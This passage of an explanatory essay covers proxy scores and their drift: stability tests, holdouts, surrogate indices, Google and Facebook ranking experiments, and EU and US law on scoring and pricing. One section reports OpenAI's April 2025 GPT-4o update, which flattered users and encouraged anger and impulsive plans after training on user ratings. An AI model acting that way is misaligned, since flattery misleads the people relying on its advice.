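The usual rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and one above 0.25 as a substantial change, so this expansion would set off an alarm. The rule ignores the number of customers and the number of groups, which both affect how much the index varies by chance. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift designed to give a PSI of about 0.25, and 27.5% of the simulated data sets fell below the threshold.

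A drift alarm doesn't show what changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that counts recent credit enquiries. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

Once outcomes arrive, the firm can also check accuracy and calibration, but all these measures can stay the same while the score's meaning changes. Suppose the provider's service gets worse in the same year its main rival closes, so unhappy customers stay. Of every 100 customers with a forecast of 0.9, 90 still renew, but the number who would recommend the firm has fallen from 70 to 40. If the model's inputs don't record rivals or service quality, the PSI stays near zero and the forecasts stay accurate. A new use of the score, such as the returns desk's, may also leave these measures unchanged.

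### Five checks that can reveal a change of meaning

| Check | What it can detect | Time needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample judged by people | A weaker link between score and construct | Weeks for each round, plus the gap between rounds | Staff time |
| Holdout group | The effects of acting on the score | A year or more for renewals | Some customers miss out on better treatment |
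| Long-running experiment | Slow effects of one particular change | Months to years | Engineering work and a delayed decision |
| Second measure that nobody optimises | A proxy that improves while something else gets worse | Days to months | Collecting data and leaving it out of training |
| Log of new uses | A change of use | Immediate, if staff report it | Some paperwork |

For the first check, the provider could interview 400 randomly chosen high scorers every six months, using the same questions each time. The interviewers should not know the scores. A comparison between two rounds has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points, so a fall from 70% to 40% would be obvious, but one from 70% to 66% would not. At 15 minutes each, the interviews take 100 hours per round.

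The provider might create a holdout by putting 5,000 of its 100,000 customers in an ordinary queue whatever their scores. If about 85% of customers renew, after a year the provider could estimate the effect of score-based queues on renewals to within about 1 percentage point. Renewals would not show whether people stayed gladly, so the provider should also ask both groups the survey questions. Large platforms use holdouts more broadly. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes Facebook's as a clean control group for measuring the combined long-term effect of many experiments.

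Long-running experiments can reveal effects that build up slowly. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to advertising as a short experiment would have suggested. Small organisations can run such tests too, but they may need most of a year. Gwern, who writes a personal website, switched advertising on and off in randomised two-day blocks for 288 days, covering about 251,000 visits. He estimated that advertising reduced traffic by 9.7%, but he could justify a loss of at most about 3%.

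A second measure helps when the main one has two possible meanings. In a search-engine experiment with six levels of advertising, *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) found that people made more searches when they saw more ads, but daily engagement was about 2% lower at the highest level than at the lowest. Perhaps people had to search again because they hadn't found what they wanted. A team that counted searches as a sign of satisfaction would have seen the increase as good news.

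A log of new uses takes little work to keep and covers changes that no statistic would reveal. Each department that starts using the score adds an entry to the auditor's list of uses and assumptions. The log depends on staff reporting honestly, and it can't record what the public does with a product.

### Forecasting the long term from the short term

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants said typical experiments last between three days and three months, too short to measure the outcomes that platforms care about most.

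Platforms therefore extrapolate, sometimes with a surrogate index, a forecast of a long-term outcome from several short-term measures. An analyst fits a model to past customers whose long-term outcomes are known, then applies it to both groups in a new experiment. The difference between the groups' average forecasts is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose past records give this formula for the chance that a new broadband customer is still there after two years:

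50% + 20 points if she set up the firm's app in her first month − 10 points if she phoned to complain

A new welcome programme raises the share of customers who set up the app from 40% to 60%, and the share who complain from 20% to 25%. The index forecasts that the app will add 4 points to retention and the complaints will subtract 0.5, for a net rise of 3.5 points.

That forecast is right only if the programme affects retention entirely through those two measures. A permanent change almost always breaks this assumption, because it keeps affecting customers after the experiment ends. Setting up the app must also cause customers to stay. If they set it up because they already planned to stay, pushing reluctant customers to install it will raise the index without changing retention.

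Finally, the relationship seen in the past must hold for the new change. Sigerson and colleagues describe how a team can break it. Past experiments might show that people who return after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so the team sends a notification every 7 days. The short-term measure improves, but the visits no longer predict later activity as they did. The index's margin of error doesn't account for mistakes like these, so the index can look very precise and still be wrong.

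Many participants distrusted indices built only from past records and preferred to build them from earlier long-running experiments, but few platforms have run enough of those. These participants also found it hard to beat the simplest option, which is to use the early effect on a measure to forecast the later effect on the same measure.

The early result of a test can even be the opposite of the later one, so a firm that stops early can make the wrong choice. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the terms in its ranking formula that favour quality. After one month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts and was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

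Most participants thought such reversals were rare, and there is evidence for that. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But two months is not very long, and if engagement measured at two weeks was a poor sign of what people value, it may be just as poor at two months. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. At a platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year, even a 5% rate would mean 500 wrong decisions. Participants also said reversals are more common in pricing, where insurers used lifetime value, and in content quality.

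### Google's experiments on advertising

Google's Search Ads group wanted to know whether people who see more ads, or worse ones, gradually learn to ignore them. This is hard to measure because changing the ads also affects clicks immediately, and that effect varies with the season and other updates. The variation can easily hide a small change in habits.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. In one, a group of users sees the changed ads for several months while another sees the usual ones. Both groups then see the same ads, so any difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier.

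This design gives no results until the end, so the team added a second comparison. Each day they showed the changed ads to a new random selection of people who normally saw the unchanged ones. If these newcomers clicked on 3.0% of the ads and the long-exposed group on 2.8%, the gap of 0.2 percentage points would be the learned effect so far, since both groups were seeing the same ads that day.

The team tracked ten changes to the system in this way. People's willingness to click shifted quickly at first, then levelled off. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the direction of the shift to quality, since people clicked less after seeing irrelevant ads or landing on poor pages. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for long-term effects, and later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

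Google's researchers noticed the problem by studying clicks, and each study usually took about three months. They report that the cut was good for both users and the business, though this is the company's own account. The experiments measured longer-term effects, but still through clicks on ads, which are at best an indirect sign of whether people found what they were looking for.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

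In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to improve users' well-being. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on leaked internal documents, the company was also worried that people were commenting and posting less.

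The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. These points were then multiplied by factors that depended on how the people knew each other. Before that adjustment, a post that started an argument with 20 significant comments scored 600 points, while a post with 400 likes scored 400.

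Tests in August 2018 looked good for the business. People spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. The first warning came from surveys that Facebook's data scientists ran repeatedly that summer, in which many users said their feeds had got worse.

Outsiders also noticed the drift. In the autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that the change rewarded divisive posts, though his company depended on Facebook for traffic. An internal report of April 2019 quoted a Polish party's social media team, which estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the new ranking. That is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India. A Facebook spokesman replied that ranking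 had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades.

The surveys therefore gave a warning within about six months, but Facebook took much longer to act on it. In spring 2020 it stopped favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health information and in a few countries. Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it reduced engagement, so the team that wanted to fix the measure had to show that the fix would not lower it.

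Facebook kept checking and revising the measure. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists leaked papers that include a survey of individual comments, a survey of a 2018 ranking holdout and a plan to stop counting bullying comments.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

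OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the tests before launch. The model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reaction.

The update had also introduced a new training signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The trial with users was not an independent check on the training, because its measures included the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and that change then appears as an improvement in the trial.

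The expert testers sensed the problem before launch. By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It began withdrawing the update on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI responded far more quickly than Facebook had, partly because the fault was visible in single conversations and OpenAI could restore an earlier version. The company promised to test for flattery and to block launches on qualitative evidence even when the figures look good.

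It also said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. An agreeable answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone choosing a film, so the same ratings became a worse guide to quality as use changed.

### When the check becomes a target

One objection is that a second measure will also become a target, and the firm will then need a third to check it. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, thinks people will almost inevitably game a measure with too much power. She cites the American bank Wells Fargo, which treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of long-term relationships. Under pressure to raise the number, staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent.

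A check on a system can also become part of what the system optimises for good reasons. Snap, which owns Snapchat, ran holdouts, withholding certain kinds of ads from some users to measure how much the ads reduced engagement. According to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025), it then used the results to build 18 models of how sensitive each user is to ads, which help to decide what to show. That should spare people some of the ads that put them off. But once the ad system optimises for engagement as measured in those holdouts, those results are no longer an independent check on it. Google did something similar when it built its long-term findings into the objective for its ads system.

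Random sampling makes gaming harder. If the firm interviews 400 of its 100,000 customers and chooses them only after the decisions are made, staff can't give special treatment to the people who will be asked. To improve the results, they would have to treat all customers better, which is what the firm wants. Sampling doesn't stop staff from coaching customers on a known question, such as whether they would recommend the firm.

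Rotating the questions makes it harder for staff to learn how to influence the answers, but answers to different questions are hard to compare over time. The provider could keep half the questions fixed to follow the trend and change the rest each round. If answers to the fixed questions improve while answers to the new ones don't, staff may have learned how to influence answers to the fixed questions.

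The third reply is to avoid using the check to set bonuses or train models. This removes the most direct pressure on it, but using the check to choose between models can have a similar effect. Suppose the provider tries 20 equally good models, surveys 400 customers about each and launches the one with the best result. If half of customers are satisfied under every model, the winner will look nearly 5 percentage points better than average by luck alone. The provider can avoid most of this by using the survey only to reject models that do badly, then interviewing new customers about the one it launches.

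The regress can also end, because the last check need not be another number. Thomas recommends looking at several measures without combining them into one score, and listening to the people affected. Such evidence is harder to optimise for but easier to overrule, as OpenAI's testers found. A check without consequences won't be gamed, but it won't change anything either, so someone must have the authority to stop a launch because of this evidence.

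## What can be done about a score that measures the wrong thing?

An organisation that finds such a gap can repair the model, restrict what the score decides, or stop scoring people. The options below are ordered roughly by how much staff would notice the change, ending with removing the score. They all assume that the organisation wants to close the gap. If it profits from the gap, as British insurers did, the law may have to require the change.

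### Changing the target

If the organisation can record a better outcome, it should train the model on that, as the hospital algorithm's manufacturer did in its experiment. This works when the outcome is recorded for enough people and those people resemble the ones the model will score. The broadband provider could train a model on survey answers from 10,000 customers, but probably not from 400.

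A small survey is still useful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, suggest collecting the better measure for a small group and using it to choose between models trained on the proxy. If half of the 400 customers would recommend the firm, the provider can estimate, to within about 6 percentage points, how accurately each model ranks customers by that answer. That is enough to distinguish a model with 60% accuracy from one with 72%, but not from one with 62%.

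Sometimes nobody can record the outcome a score should measure, as with crimes that never lead to an arrest. The team can then simulate that outcome under a range of assumptions and check whether its choice of model depends on those assumptions.

### Dropping a feature

Developers often give a model every available feature, expecting those that don't help to have little effect. This is reasonable for predicting the target, but when the target has label bias, an extra feature can make the score a worse guide to the construct. Removing a feature can also do harm, so developers need a way to tell which ones to remove.

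Zanger-Tishler and colleagues provide a test for whether a model should include a feature. Among people who are alike on the model's other features, the developer compares how the feature relates to the proxy with how it relates to the true outcome. If the two relationships have opposite signs, the developer should leave the feature out.

Policing shows how the signs can differ. Suppose that in each of two districts, half the residents have an 80% chance of offending in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest three-quarters of offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The table covers only residents with no arrest last year.

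| District | Will offend this year | Will be arrested this year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 39% | 29% |
| Lightly policed | 47% | 12% |

A clean record is stronger evidence that someone doesn't offend where police detect more offences. Residents with clean records in the heavily policed district are therefore less likely to offend than those elsewhere, but they are still more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrest and uses the district as an input will wrongly rank them as more dangerous. A model that doesn't use the district will give both groups the same score, which is also wrong but less so.

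The general result compares a fuller model, which uses the feature, with a simpler one that leaves it out. Both predict the proxy, and the comparison is of their squared errors on the true outcome:

fuller model's error − simpler model's error ≥ −2 × average covariance

The covariance here is between the fuller model's forecast and the true outcome, among people who match on the other features. If it is negative, meaning that one tends to rise as the other falls, the right-hand side is positive and the fuller model must be worse. If it is positive, the inequality doesn't show which model is better. The rule about opposite signs is a special case, in which the forecast rises or falls in a straight line with the feature.

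Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had real records of re-arrest but had to simulate reoffending. Leaving out whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area improved predictions of reoffending when they assumed that people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but worsened them when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A court would therefore need outside evidence on offending before applying the rule.

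Their health example had that evidence, because the data from the hospital study (in a synthetic version that protects patients' privacy) include later illness. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the number of places in the programme. It also selected more Black patients. Both models predicted cost, so a hospital that can't yet change its target could make this improvement first.

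For the broadband provider, the obvious candidate for removal is the field that records whether another provider serves the customer's street. Among people who have stayed ten years, those with no alternative are more likely to renew but probably less likely to recommend the firm. If a survey confirms this, the provider should remove the field from any score the helpline treats as a measure of loyalty. The finance team should keep using it because it helps forecast revenue. The provider should also check that postcodes don't reintroduce the same information into the helpline's score.

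### Limiting what the score may decide

Limiting the score's effect is useful even if nobody has worked out what the score measures. Suppose the provider promises that no caller will wait longer than fifteen minutes. With the same staff and equal numbers of high and low scorers, Ben's wait falls from twenty minutes to fifteen and Anna's rises from two to seven. The score now changes the wait by eight minutes instead of eighteen. Ben still waits longer than Anna for a reason unrelated to his need, but a mistake in his score adds less to his wait.

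The same approach works for prices. The UK's rule that a renewing customer may not pay more than an equivalent new one is a strict cap. Caps are less useful for yes-or-no decisions, such as when the returns desk must either accept or refuse Ben's return. For those decisions, the provider could require staff to find a reason other than the score before they turn anyone down.

The provider can also confine the score to its original use. A written policy may not be enough, because reusing an existing score always takes less work than building a new one. It is safer to give each department only the information it needs for its own work. The advertising team needs to know the average value of customers recruited through each channel, and averages over a thousand people are far more reliable than individual scores. If the data team sends it those averages and never circulates named scores, the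 helpline will have no individual scores to reuse.

Restricting a score to its original use only helps if that use was sound. It would not have helped the hospital, which used the cost forecast for exactly the purpose it intended.

### Giving up the prediction

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that organisations should often not predict at all. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. Examples include a college admitting applicants by their predicted first-year grades and a company sorting callers by customer lifetime value. The definition excludes a college that applies a fixed test score or ranks whole schools, and a company that compares the average value of its advertising channels.

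They raise seven objections. Earlier sections covered three of them: the target may not match the construct, people respond strategically, and a good forecast doesn't establish what action to take. The other four are new: the people in the training data differ from the people scored, social outcomes are hard to predict by any method, technical fixes don't remove differences in performance between groups, and a proper appeals system uses up the savings that justified automation. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight consequential applications and found at least partial evidence for every objection in each one.

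An invented example shows how the objections combine. A state replaces its minimum driving age with a model and licenses the teenagers it rates as low risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more licensed teenagers. But the training data include nobody under 16, and because accidents are rare, the developers use speeding violations as a proxy for them. Living in a wealthy neighbourhood lowers a teenager's predicted risk, so families move to such neighbourhoods. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail can't find out why, and families can't plan ahead as they could when eligibility depended only on age.

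Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them before use. They say that civil society currently has to prove the harm.

Human judgement relies on proxies too. The selectors at St George's, for example, used surnames. Wang and colleagues accept that human decisions are noisy, costly and biased, and that a person deciding case by case never has to state a goal. They also cite Johnson and Zhang's argument against fixed rules, which is that officials pick categories by intuition, rarely test whether they work and divide continuous quantities such as income at crude thresholds. But Wang and colleagues don't think these faults are inevitable. Officials could test their rules, and for a range of tasks a well-designed formula simple enough to work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning.

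In a related defence, Kleinberg and colleagues say that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that in every real policy problem they examined, choosing the best action also required knowing what the action would do.

People also rely on proxies, so switching off a model does not by itself remove the problem. This is a weaker argument against placing the burden of proof on developers, because those who believe their model beats the alternatives can be asked to demonstrate it. Whether to switch off a model depends largely on what would replace it. A helpline can ask callers whether their connection is down and serve those who say yes first. This measures need directly and requires no forecast. A judge deciding on bail has no such question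 to ask, and without the score would still have to guess what the defendant will do.

Teams can also have this argument before they build anything. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for that stage about whether the task is legitimate for prediction.

### What European law restricts

The European Union's AI Act comes close to banning some changes in what a score is used for. Article 5(1)(c) prohibits "social scoring", in which an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

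The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, interpret these terms broadly. Private companies are covered as well as public bodies, and social behaviour includes paying debts and using services. Unfavourable treatment need not cause any particular harm and can consist of rewarding other people. The same rules apply when one organisation produces the score and another uses it.

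On this reading, a CLV score from a trained model would probably count as an evaluation of social behaviour, and Ben's twenty minutes on hold would count as unfavourable treatment. Whether using the score this way is lawful then depends on the context and on whether the treatment is proportionate. The table applies these two tests to the broadband provider by analogy.

| Use of the score | Where the data came from | Likely position under Article 5(1)(c) |
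|---|---|---|
| Capping spending on advertising | The provider's own records | Allowed |
| Ordering the helpline queue | The provider's own records | Probably allowed, unless the wait is excessive |
| Refusing a refund because the customer may leave | The provider's own records | Doubtful, because being likely to leave is not misconduct |
| Selling the score to a life insurer, which raises a premium | An unrelated context | Probably banned |

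The last row resembles an example in the guidelines, in which a life insurer gets spending data from a bank and uses AI to set premiums or refuse cover, although the data have no bearing on eligibility. The guidelines contrast this with lawful scoring for a specific, legitimate purpose. Such scoring includes certain financial credit scores, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices under the EU Artificial Intelligence*. Each case needs its own assessment, and the company has to show that its data are relevant and the treatment is proportionate.

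The first test concerns where the data came from, not what the score means. A helpline using only its own firm's records could mistake customers' inertia for loyalty for years and still pass easily. The ban therefore restrains a score reused in another industry much more than one reused by another department of the same firm.

The guidelines also discuss insurance pricing under Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerability. They say that charging lower-income customers more for the same cover, by exploiting their situation, can impose a significant financial burden. The ban might cover price walking if an AI system picked out poorer customers, but it applies only if the harm is significant, and an extra £30 a year may not be enough.

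EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice add to people's rights under it. One of them, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a German company that estimated whether people would meet their payment commitments. The Court held that producing such a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A scoring company is therefore not exempt just because a bank makes the final decision.

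In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how personal data had led to the result. A bare formula is not enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh the competing interests. Ben could perhaps use these rulings if the provider refused him a contract, but a long wait on the phone is probably not significant enough. Even from a full explanation, he would learn only how his records produced £132, and he would have to work out for himself that renewing is a poor sign of loyalty.

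### What American law restricts

In the United States, the main federal proposal concerns disclosure. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), issued on 19 August, accepts that Congress has not given the agency power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. It argues that where shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business that personalises prices should clearly disclose that it does so, on what basis, and from what types of data. It considers failure to disclose this likely to be an unfair or deceptive practice.

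Telling a customer that a price is "specially selected" would not be enough, but telling her that it reflects her estimated willingness to pay, based on past purchases through her account, probably would be. In one of the FTC's examples, a rideshare company charges a passenger more because she has no rival's app on her phone, much as the broadband provider would charge Anna more because she never compares prices. Insurance and credit are treated differently because people expect those prices to depend on personal details.

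The FTC approved the proposed policy statement by two votes to none, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). Comments closed on 25 September, and *Mapping The Shifting Landscape Of Algorithmic Pricing Laws* (Tonsager, Ponder and Kim, 2026) still described the statement as a proposal on 1 October. Even a final version would not bind anyone, and the FTC would have to prove a breach of existing law in each case.

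Some states have gone further. Faegre Drinker's *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026) gives the position in late August:

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Maryland, New Jersey | Enacted bans on personalised pricing for groceries |
| Connecticut | Enacted a law covering retailers and delivery services more broadly |
| New York | Disclosure law in effect |
| California | Bill restricting "surveillance pricing" still pending |

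California's attorney general is also using an existing law, the state's privacy act. In January 2026 he began investigating whether businesses that use personal information to set individual prices were breaching the act, according to BCLP's *Second Sweep* (2026).

All these rules are hard to apply to loyalty schemes. Retail trade groups have opposed the FTC's proposal, arguing that shops don't use personal data to raise prices and that broad disclosure duties would discourage ordinary member discounts. Faegre Drinker points out that the proposal draws no clear line between personalised price increases and member discounts. BCLP thinks the FTC is more worried about increases than discounts. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a shop can charge its regulars more by raising the list price and giving everyone else a discount.

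The FTC's tests for deception and unfairness apply regardless of the firm's intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

Discrimination law is more contested. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break civil rights law by using tests that excluded Black workers and had no proven connection to the job, even without meaning to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such "disparate impact" cases low priority, arguing that such liability pushes businesses to balance their results by race. The order did not repeal the statutes, and states and private individuals can still bring cases where the law allows.

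The dispute matters a great deal for scores because a law that required proof of intent would probably never reach a model like the hospital's, whose makers left race out and wanted to help the sickest patients. The opposing worry is also real, since almost any useful predictor is related to some group. Employment law partly answers that worry by letting an employer defend a test that the job requires, unless a less discriminatory alternative would serve as well. Retraining a model on another target is a direct way to look for such an alternative.

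### What disclosure achieves, and what a limit achieves

Disclosure helps people who can act on it. It might have let Dan correct the bank fault that put him in the long queue. It can also discourage a price rise. Raising Anna's price by £30 earns the provider more only if her renewal probability stays above 0.8. If a notice on her bill prompts her to compare prices and that probability falls to 0.75, the provider earns more by leaving her price unchanged.

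A neighbour with no other provider in her street gets the same notice but can't switch. Her probability stays well above 0.8, so the provider raises her price and tells her so. People who don't read the notice, or who are too ill or busy to deal with it, are in the same position. A limit on how the score is used protects them without requiring them to do anything. But it also restricts the firm, and some of the cost may fall on other customers, as it did on new motor policyholders in Britain.

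The FTC has left open whether a price can be unfair even when the business has disclosed everything. Any answer has to cover the neighbour's case, because she would know exactly why she was being charged more and would still have to pay the higher price.
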